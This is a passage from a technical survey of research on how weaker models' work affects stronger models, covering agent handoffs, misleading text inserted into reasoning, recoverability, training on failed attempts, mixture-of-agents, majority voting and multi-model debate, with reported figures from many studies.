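Coding may be an unusually bad case for escalation. Ganz and colleagues also used 535 tasks from tests by Laban's team, in which a user reveals the requirements one message at a time. The strong model took over after the first message, halfway through, or just before the last message. Opus recovered 86% of the gap to its own score, averaged over five kinds of task. Haiku, taking over from Opus, kept only 31%.

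Some losses don't show in the average. On programming problems, Opus scored 92% alone, 88% when it took over after Haiku's first reply, and 80% when it wrote only the final reply. Haiku scored 65% alone. Sol scored 95% alone and between 94% and 96% after Luna's replies.

On web search, the strong model lost almost nothing. The test used 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are obscure facts that take a long search to find. Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over from Luna. It also finished in 30.4 more steps on average, compared with 33.4 when it started from scratch, so Luna's searches seem to have helped somewhat.

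Ganz and colleagues attribute these differences to the information available at the handoff. In the coding tasks, the full description is available from the start, so the weak model has time to settle on a wrong diagnosis and write code based on it. When the requirements arrive gradually, neither model can solve the whole task until the last message, and by then the strong model has taken over. In a web search, the trajectory contains the pages the weak model found, which are useful even if its reasoning about them was poor, and a bad search leaves no broken files.

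This explanation is plausible, but the three settings also differ in length, scoring and tools, so no single comparison tests it. The researchers also tried only the full trajectory in the two extra settings. In a web search, removing the trajectory might well hurt performance, because that would also remove the evidence.

The coding study has other limits. It tested two pairs of models on one benchmark. The models date from 2025 and 2026 and are no longer their companies' newest. Each configuration ran once per task, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between tasks, not variation between repeated runs of the same task. The study also didn't test the strong model on an equally long trajectory of its own, or on a weak model's trajectory with the mistakes corrected and the style unchanged. Without those comparisons, its results can't properly separate the effect of wrong content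 from the effects of style or length.

### Results with other models

Signs of the same problem appeared in 2025, when *Recovery-Bench* started agents from the changed environments and action histories of failed attempts at command-line tasks. Letta (2025), which makes context-management software for agents, concluded that both the damage to the environment and the errors in the history made recovery difficult. Models also ranked differently than they did from a clean start. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh tasks but much better at recovering from failed ones, so the ability to recover seems partly separate from general skill.

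*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the coding findings. Its weak model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. The weak model handed over to GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol after 30% or 75% of the steps it would have taken alone. The strong model either had the whole trajectory in its context or started a new session with the trajectory in a log file, which it could open and search. In both cases, it inherited the weak model's files.

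The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Qwen alone solved 29.2%.

| Strong model | Alone | Takes over at 30%, text in context | Takes over at 30%, log file | Takes over at 75%, text in context | Takes over at 75%, log file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1% | 51.3% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 47.8% | 62.0% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
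| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 73.5% | 70.8% | 58.4% | 67.3% |

After a late handoff with the text in context, Kimi K3 solved barely half as many tasks as it did alone, and its score was closer to Qwen's than to its own solo score. Using the log file instead recovered 9 to 14 points at the 75% mark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the losses were smaller, but a log file again helped all three models after a late handoff. Across both sets of tasks and both switching points, the log file did at least as well as text in context in 11 of 12 comparisons.

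Small differences in these results mean little. For example, *AgentBaton* lists two scores, 61.1% and 69.0%, for GLM-5.3 alone on DeepSWE at the same effort setting. So the early handoff that appears to have improved Sol's score may have had no real effect. Kimi K3's losses of 26 and 36 points with the text in context are much too large to dismiss this way.

The strong model can still read all of the text in a log file, so the improvement suggests that a model can benefit from having the record as long as it isn't forced to continue it. But switching to a log file also changed the format and started a fresh session, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

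*AgentBaton* also tested weak models taking over from strong ones and found, as Ganz and colleagues had, that the weak model often benefits from the strong one's text. When Qwen took over 30% of the way through Kimi K3's work on DeepSWE, it solved 69.9% of the tasks with Kimi's text in its context and 56.6% with a log file instead. When Sol was the strong model, neither method was consistently better. The researchers suggest this may be because Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so Qwen had less to learn from.

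The best moment to switch from a weak model to a strong one may depend on the task. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, trained a simple statistical model to decide when to switch, using signs of trouble such as repeated or invalid actions. On 274 household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld, this rule led to 159 successes, compared with 137 for switching at a fixed step with a similar average cost. The strong model continued from where the weak one stopped, and it often completed tasks that the weak model failed alone. Because it took over partway through in both cases, the comparison doesn't measure how much the strong model lost by starting late.

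### When the full record helps

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) appears to contradict the advice to remove the trajectory. KC and Budathoki interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had another agent take over. That agent received either the files alone or the files with a full record of events, a free-form summary or a structured note.

| Model that took over | Solved with files alone | Gain from the full record | 95% confidence interval |
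|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | +6.1 | 1.1 to 11.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | +6.6 | 1.1 to 12.2 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3% | +14.9 | 8.8 to 21.0 |

The record also cut the median number of agent events (actions and their results) by 57% to 59%, because the new agent didn't have to rediscover what the old one had tried. The researchers call this extra work "handoff debt".

The main difference from the escalation studies is that none of these models was clearly stronger than the one it replaced. Gemma and Devstral solved fewer tasks than Qwen when all three had only the files, so these handoffs were closer to downshifts, and the text helped in downshifts in the other studies too. Devstral, which had the lowest score, gained the most.

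The prompts also differed. KC and Budathoki presented the record as historical notes from a previous agent, told the new agent not to treat them as the truth, and asked it to check important claims against the files. Ganz and colleagues told Opus only that a different model had done the work. We don't know how much the stronger warning helped, because KC and Budathoki included it in every version of their prompt.

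Part of the gain also came from not breaking files that already solved the task. At the 61 of 181 handoff points where Devstral inherited such files, it kept them working 95.1% of the time with the full record, but only 77.0% with the files alone. At the 110 handoff points where work remained and the existing code wasn't broken, the record raised the solve rates by 3.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

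The record could also mislead. KC and Budathoki found cases where the new agent relied too heavily on the old one's interpretation and continued an unproductive approach, and others where the notes left out a crucial test command or warning. For Gemma, both kinds of note slightly lowered the solve rate at the points where work remained, while the full record raised it.

### What to pass on when restarting is impossible

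A user can usually delete a weak model's code and start again, but some actions can't be undone. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If a weak model has already paid, a strong model that starts from scratch may pay twice, and one that takes the payment to mean the job is complete won't send the receipt.

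Their system uses the user's request, the history and the tools' confirmations to record what is already fixed and what remains to be done. It does this before the strong model proposes anything, so the strong model can't drop an unfinished task from the record by overlooking it. The strong model then plans all the remaining work, and software checks the whole plan against the record before allowing any changes. In the example, the software would reject a plan that makes a second payment or never sends the receipt.

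Deng and colleagues tested this in five tool-using environments, with GPT-5.4-mini as the weak model and GPT-5.5 as the strong one. The two models together solved 70.8% of the tasks on average and cost about 35% as much as GPT-5.5 alone, which solved 69.6%. A second pair, Luna and Sol, solved 70.8% and cost 22% as much as Sol alone, which solved 70.0%.

So a strong model can take over a weak one's work with no measurable loss, at least on tasks where a tool can confirm progress. A tool's receipt is easier to trust than a weak model's opinion about the cause of a bug. The checks on the plan may also explain some of the success, so the result doesn't show that a better record alone is enough. If the system leaves an obligation out of the record, the later checks won't detect the omission.

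## Can a reasoning model recover from misleading text placed in its reasoning?

In the running-total task, the flawed text was in earlier turns, so a model in thinking mode could read it and then start its reasoning from scratch. Misleading text can also appear inside the reasoning. For example, a search result may arrive halfway through, or a developer may have a cheap model write part of the reasoning and an expensive model write the rest. The model then has to continue unfinished reasoning that it did not entirely write.

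In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested how 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters handle text placed in their reasoning. One test used misleading text, and the other used correct text from a stronger model.

### Off-topic text on problems the model can solve

The first test measures recoverability, or how often a model still reaches the right answer after misleading text interrupts its reasoning. For mathematics, Li and Goyal used 200 questions that all 15 models had answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts. They cut off a model's reasoning partway through, added "Wait. Let me think", and pasted in the first fifth of the reasoning that the same model had written for a different question. The model then continued from there, and would solve the wrong problem if it carried on with the pasted text.

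So the test measures how well a model resists off-topic reasoning, which doesn't come from a weaker model and needn't contain errors. When Li and Goyal used text from five other models instead, most scores changed by only a few points, so the source of the text mattered little.

On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in code. Their scores on ordinary mathematics tests were a poor guide to how often they recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. But stronger models weren't generally worse at recovering. The other four models with high test scores recovered 72% to 88% of the time, and the model with the lowest test scores recovered 60.6%.

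Recovery was hardest when the off-topic text came at the start. The last column of the table shows the results for that case when Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning.

| Model | At the start | After 20% | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% | At the start, own opening kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0% | 79.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 64.5% |
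| Qwen3-32B | 32.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5% | 29.0% | 36.5% | 41.0% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 55.9% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Models usually begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suggest that this anchors the rest of the reasoning. The large gain at the start supports this, since the restatement adds no new information. But the change seems to have had some other effect as well, because scores also moved at later points, where the model's opening should already have been in place. AM-Thinking-32B gained 34 points at the 60% mark, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points at the 80% mark.

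### Correct reasoning on problems the model can't solve

The second test measures what Li and Goyal call guidability. They took questions that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. Only ten of the models failed enough mathematics questions for this test. On the questions that were too hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Some of these successes may not be due to the guidance, since a model could have solved a few of the questions by itself.

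On each model's own set of hard questions, the rates were higher (19.7% to 35.0%), but 18.6% of the guiding excerpts already contained the right answer. When R1-Qwen-1.5B had 80% of the stronger model's reasoning, it solved 43.0% of the questions, although 46.2% of the excerpts contained the answer, so it must have abandoned some correct answers. The results for code looked better, but for three of the seven models in a follow-up check, answering immediately after the excerpt worked about as well as reasoning further.

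Unfamiliar style wasn't the obstacle, since the models still succeeded at least 98% of the time when a stronger model's opening was added to problems they could already solve. In the coding handoffs, a strong model's trajectory did help a weak one, but the weak model could solve many of those tasks alone. Guidance may help a model most on problems it can almost solve by itself.

### When the inserted reasoning is wrong

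An earlier experiment more directly tested the effect of a weaker model's text. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that had led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer and placed it at the start of the reasoning of related models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steeply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

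The inserted text was a complete wrong solution, including a final answer, so to recover, a model had to reconsider a problem that looked solved. Yang and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally wrong solution by a strong model, so the result shows that wrong reasoning does harm, but not whether the strength of the model that wrote it matters.

They also tested off-topic text. The larger models almost always recognised such text as unhelpful when asked to judge it, but they often followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. With short off-topic passages, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In 28 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the 70-billion-parameter model kept working on the off-topic question, and it usually stopped to check its work on that question.

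Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They started from correct reasoning by nine models and usually made only one change, such as adding a wrong deduction or an invented fact. In most cases, the models recovered almost perfectly. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them.

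One experiment also switched models 30% of the way through the reasoning. QwQ-32B reached the right answer on 97.1% of problems when it continued from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, compared with 99.3% when it continued from its own. All the models could solve these problems, and the reasoning came from successful attempts, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of the weak model's style, which was small.

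But style can also matter. When von Recum and colleagues had an ordinary chat model rewrite the reasoning without changing its content, accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The rewriting removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". Models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of their sentences, but in only about 8% after the rewritten passage, and most of them also wrote much less. Expressing doubt seems to help models notice a bad step, although the shorter reasoning could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

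A model can even recover after it seems to have accepted a wrong answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in the reasoning:

benefit of stopping now = *π* − *Φ*

Here *π* is the chance that the model would be right if it answered immediately, and *Φ* is the chance that it will be right if it keeps reasoning. They chose 90 points in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at which it had a correct answer, and inserted a sentence or two claiming that a different, wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately. If it could continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. Stopping it right after the false correction would therefore have lowered its accuracy by about 61 percentage points.

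This model recovered only 60.6% of the time in Li and Goyal's test. The amount of misleading text probably explains much of the difference. After a short false claim, the model can still use its own correct work, but a long passage about another problem gives it a new line of thought to follow.

### How students acquire a teacher's poor recovery

The 15 models differ in size, data and training methods, so comparing them can't show what causes poor recovery. Li and Goyal therefore ran controlled training experiments. They fine-tuned copies of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, each on solutions from one of three teacher models. AM-Thinking-32B recovered poorly, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B recovered much more often (79.7% and 71.8%). The students trained only on solutions with correct answers.

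After about 300 training steps, AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often than the other students, even though all had similar scores on ordinary problems and similar guidability. Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap in recovery.

This is inheritance through training. The student's tendency to follow off-topic text is in its weights. A developer couldn't have prevented this by removing wrong answers from the training data, because there weren't any. Nor would the usual tests have given a warning, since AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics scores of the 15 models. (A later section covers off-model fine-tuning more generally.)

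Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, but they didn't identify which part of the style is responsible. The rewriting experiment suggests that the cause may be too little doubt in the teacher's solutions, but nobody has tested this. The comparison also includes only one teacher with poor recovery, so we don't know how reliably students acquire this trait from other teachers.

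Reinforcement learning largely reversed the loss of recoverability. Li and Goyal applied it to the two AM-Thinking-32B students at step 400, when further fine-tuning had stopped helping. Their recoverability rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, reaching the level of the other teachers' students, while their scores on ordinary problems rose by only 5.4% to 7.6%.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning had shown the students only successful solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also let them make mistakes and rewarded them for recovering. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B was trained with it and still recovered poorly.

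The amount of training data also mattered. LIMO-32B, which its developers fine-tuned on 817 carefully chosen examples, had the worst recoverability in mathematics of all 15 models, at 29.3%. In Li and Goyal's own experiments, students trained on 600 or about 800 such examples didn't always recover badly, but their recoverability varied widely between saved versions with similar test scores. Students trained on more than 8,000 examples were much more consistent. With a small data set, a developer who picks the version with the best test score could therefore get good or poor recovery by chance.

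### Training on failed attempts

If models recover poorly because they have seen too few mistakes, training could start from mistakes. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026). They used 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they kept the beginning of one failed attempt and trained the model to continue from there.

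The reason for this is partly mathematical. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward:

√(*p*(1 − *p*))

This is about 0.22 when *p* = 0.95 and peaks at 0.5 when *p* = 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore cut each failed attempt at the point where the model's chance of still succeeding was closest to 50%.

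Training the model on problems with failed beginnings raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the failed beginnings raised it only to 40.7%, while training on new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%.

Training on failed beginnings improved recovery more clearly. When each model had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model, 6.5 for the model trained on failed beginnings, and 16.9 for the one trained on medium-difficulty problems. The two trained models had similar test scores, so greater mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the better recovery.

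Training on failures also made the model benefit less from correct reasoning. The first 30% of a correct solution raised the original model's accuracy by 20.0 points, but the trained model's by only 12.1. The trained model had apparently learned to rely less on earlier reasoning, whether right or wrong. This could be a disadvantage when the text comes from a stronger model. The study covers only one small model and only mathematics, so it's unclear whether larger models would respond the same way.

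Fine-tuning can use failed attempts too. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's failed attempts in half, sampled new endings and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to produce only the new endings, with the failed beginnings left in its context. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions and 30.0% before either kind of training. On several other tests, the advantage over ordinary solutions was only about a point. Test scores are weak evidence of recoverability, so these gains don't show how well the model would handle inserted text.

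### Can a failed attempt still be rescued?

An attempt that ends in a wrong answer may still have been salvageable. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to find where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning went wrong on competition problems. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the text. After the switch, the model often wrote many more steps that each made sense but built on the error.

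Zhu and colleagues then went back to the last valid step and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed attempts, at least one continuation reached the right answer. They call these failures locally recoverable. But the new continuations started before the error, so the model didn't have to overcome it. This result shows that some failures came from an unlucky step rather than a lack of ability. It doesn't measure how often the model can recover with the error still in its reasoning.

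*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. The researchers cut off the reasoning of five open models at the 75% mark, when most errors had probably already happened, and had the models write the rest again. When the original answer was wrong, the models reached the same wrong answer in 14.0% to 61.7% of cases, depending on the model and the test. They repeated correct answers more often in every comparison. So models often abandoned their first wrong answer even with most of the failed reasoning in place, although the new answer could also be wrong.

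There may also be a point after which recovery becomes unlikely. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, restarted failed attempts by Qwen3-4B from ten evenly spaced points. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from the early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later point and stayed low after that.

### Why thinking mode can still protect against earlier answers

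Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed accurate in the running-total task even when all their earlier answers were wrong, but in Li and Goyal's test, Qwen3-32B recovered only 32.5% of the time when its reasoning began with off-topic text. The difference could be due to where the text was placed, since the wrong totals were outside the current reasoning, while the off-topic text made the model start partway through the wrong problem.

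Jeon and colleagues found direct evidence that where an instruction is placed affects whether a model recovers from failed reasoning. They cut off the failed reasoning and added a short instruction, such as to solve the problem a different way. The instruction made almost no difference when they placed it inside the model's own reasoning, but it often led the model to a correct answer when they sent it as a new user message. They used this finding to build a correction system that also chooses where to cut the reasoning. The system raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 37.1% to 55.3%.

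Some of that gain probably comes from models finishing their answers within the length limit. The limit was strict and often cut answers off, and the system's standard message included a request to resolve the problem concisely. When the limit was doubled, the system's lead over the best competing method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

A model that resists harmful requests well in the user's message won't necessarily do so when they appear in its reasoning, or vice versa. Yang and colleagues tested both placements. In one model family, the larger models resisted better when the request was in the message, but the smallest resisted best when it was in the reasoning.

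A stricter test would give the same models the same wrong solution, once as an earlier answer and once inside their current reasoning, with equal room to finish. If the earlier answer did less harm, that would also help explain why handoffs in *AgentBaton* usually worked better with a log file than with text in context.

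## When do weaker models' answers help a stronger one?

Weaker models' answers can raise a stronger model's score when a developer shows it several finished answers and asks it to write a better one, although extra answers from the stronger model itself often help more. In the handoffs and inserted reasoning described so far, the model instead had to continue unfinished work.

### Mixture-of-Agents

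*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. In the first layer, six open models answer a request separately. In the second, each model reads all six answers and writes a new one. In the third, a single aggregator model reads the new answers and writes the final reply. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, and an instruction to write a refined reply rather than copy them.

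On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares replies to 805 requests with GPT-4's own replies. The score is the win rate, corrected for length. The six open models together scored 65.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the leading model on this test, scored 57.5%.

Wang and colleagues concluded that models tend to write better replies after seeing other models' answers, even weaker ones. Their clearest evidence is that GPT-4o's score rose from 57.5% to 65.7% when it combined answers from six open models, none of which scored above 51.3% alone. However, those answers had already gone through a round of rewriting, so they may have been better than anything the six models wrote by themselves.

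Other models' gains varied widely. Qwen1.5-110B rose from 43.9% to 61.3% with two layers, but the answers it read included some from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models. WizardLM itself rose only from 51.3% to 52.9%. The scores also reflect which reply a GPT-4 judge prefers, so a reply that merges six answers could win by covering more points without being more accurate.

### Mixed answers or more of the best model's answers?

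Reading six answers might help the aggregator regardless of which models wrote them. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking all six answers from WizardLM and keeping Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. The aggregator scored 65.7% with these answers, compared with 59.1% with answers from six different models.

Wang and colleagues had made a similar comparison and found mixing better, by 61.3% to 56.7%. But their repeated answers came from Qwen1.5-110B, which wasn't the best model. When WizardLM supplied all the answers in their experiments, the score was 63.8%, also higher than the mixture's.

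Li and colleagues then measured how much the quality and the diversity of the answers mattered. For about 70 mixtures on each of three tests (general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics), they fitted

*t* = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*

Here *t* is the accuracy of the final answers, *q* is the average accuracy of the models that supply the answers, and *d* is the diversity of those answers, roughly the number of truly different ones. Increasing either *q* or *d* raised *t*, but an increase of one standard deviation in *q* raised it 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same increase in *d*.

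Adding a weaker model's answers usually increases diversity but lowers average quality, so it helps only if those answers are different enough to make up for their lower quality. In one test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from a small Qwen model and then added answers from a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the second model was as accurate as the first, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5 points less accurate.

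### Why a vote can lose to its best member

Suppose a strong model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, two weaker models manage 60% each, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right if the strong model is right and at least one weaker model agrees, or if the strong model is wrong and both weaker ones are right:

0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.672 + 0.072 = 0.744

The vote is right 74.4% of the time, 5.6 points less than the strong model alone. The weaker models' votes correct the strong model on 7.2% of questions and overrule its right answer on 12.8%. Each weaker model would have to be right two thirds of the time for the vote to match the strong model.

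The problem here comes from counting every vote equally. If the models' errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the strong model and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each weaker one. Two weaker votes total 0.81, so they should not overrule the strong model. If four weaker models all disagree with it, their votes total 1.62 and should overrule it.

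Real models' errors are far from independent. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would decide every vote, and accuracy would fall to 60%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often didn't pick the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors.

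Diversity helps when it doesn't lower quality. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of equally capable models, and voting produced fewer wrong answers in the more diverse groups on all ten benchmarks.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. They took the majority vote over 16 answers from one model and replaced it only if enough of a second model's eight answers agreed on a different one. They then counted the errors this corrected and the new ones it introduced.

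When the second model was the weaker one, it introduced more errors than it corrected at a threshold of five or six matching answers, but corrected more than it introduced at seven or eight. The overall change in accuracy was only between −1.2 and +0.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero at every threshold. No combination clearly beat the stronger model alone. For the two pairs that included the weakest model, voting over the stronger model's eight answers was more accurate than combining both models' answers.

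### Reading the answers or starting fresh

A model that reads other answers can examine their reasoning instead of just counting votes, but the answers can also mislead it. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compared how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered competition problems after reading four earlier solutions with how it answered them from scratch.

| Correct solutions among the four | After reading them | Fresh attempt | Vote among the four |
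|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points. The model also wrote much less, averaging 1,737 tokens compared with 8,310 in a fresh attempt, so it may have accepted the earlier work instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly took fewer steps after reading a weaker model's coding record. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so the loss doesn't come only from copying relevant mistakes.

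The study covers one small model and 60 problems, and the gain with one correct solution wasn't statistically significant. The solutions also came from the same kind of model as the reader. With a stronger reader and weaker solutions, reading the solutions should compare less favorably with making fresh attempts, because the reader's fresh attempts would succeed more often and the four solutions would more often all be wrong.

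A larger study of agents, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues), found a similar pattern across 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of working together. The best predictor of whether adding agents helped was how well a single agent did alone. If the single agent scored above a certain threshold, adding more was unlikely to help. On two sets of programming and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases.

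### Debate between unequal models

In a debate, models answer separately, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote before and after two rounds of debate on questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

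| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini, no vote or debate | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
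| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate improved the vote in 5 of the 15 cases, but only one group ended up ahead of a single GPT-4o-mini, by 1.4 points. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

Across their experiments, Wynn and colleagues found that models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the prompt asked them to examine the other answers and treat them as additional advice. Offering a reward for correct answers in the prompt didn't reduce the harmful changes. So telling a model to judge what it reads isn't enough to keep it from abandoning correct answers.

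Models also change their answers without any outside influence, and Wynn and colleagues did not control for this. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did, in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using debates among five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when a copy reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others'. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change, 960 switched to another copy's answer once the copy saw what the others had chosen. Of these switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

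Debate among copies of the same model therefore slightly improved individual answers on balance. But the final vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies read one another's full reasoning or only reconsidered their own answers.

Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In a mixed group, a strong model that alone had the right answer would therefore seldom persuade the others.

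The strong model may also give in to the weaker ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, Qwen3-4B scored 87.81% alone and 87.04% after debating copies of itself. The best mixed group, in which it debated two smaller models, scored 84.52%. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that stronger models change their answers less often than weaker ones in debate, so some of this harm may shrink as models improve.

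### Worked examples with wrong answers

Wrong answers sometimes do little harm because the model benefits from other information in the text. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave models classification and multiple-choice tasks with worked examples. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The models benefited mainly from seeing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. When the possible labels were unknown, even random English words worked significantly better than no labels.

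But with two possible labels, about half of random labels will be right by chance, and the errors follow no pattern. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found a significant drop in performance when every example had the wrong label. If the labels were swapped consistently, models could learn the swapped rule, and they followed it better with more examples. In Liu's experiment, models rarely answered "dog" when every example had the label "cat", which fits the 2022 finding that the set of labels matters.

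A weaker model's scattered errors might therefore do little harm in a set of examples, while a misconception it repeats every time could teach the stronger model a false rule. But labels are only one kind of output, and Codex wrote worse programs after reading buggy examples, even though the examples were formatted correctly.

### Facts, checks and track records

Even a wrong answer can help if it contains a fact the model reading it lacks. Farmanfarmaian tested this with problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong solution. The model got 76.7% of these problems right after reading the solutions and none without them. The pages a weaker model finds in a web search can help a stronger one in the same way.

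Wrong suggestions are also less dangerous when software can check them. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve a problem and ran them. If at least six agreed on an answer that differed from the original vote, that answer replaced it. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none, whereas eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. The programs came from the same model as the original answers, so this isn't direct evidence about help from weaker models. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem.

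Past performance can show how much weight to give each model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) left out the strongest model in each of 16 groups and combined the forecasts of pairs of weaker models. The forecasts were about real events, such as election results or market prices. They learned the weights from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model.

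Peng and colleagues used test scores to identify those pairs as the best among an average of about 70 per group, so luck probably explains some of the pairs' success. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, but only 6% did with a simple average. A developer who doesn't know how reliable each model is would therefore usually do better relying on the strongest one.

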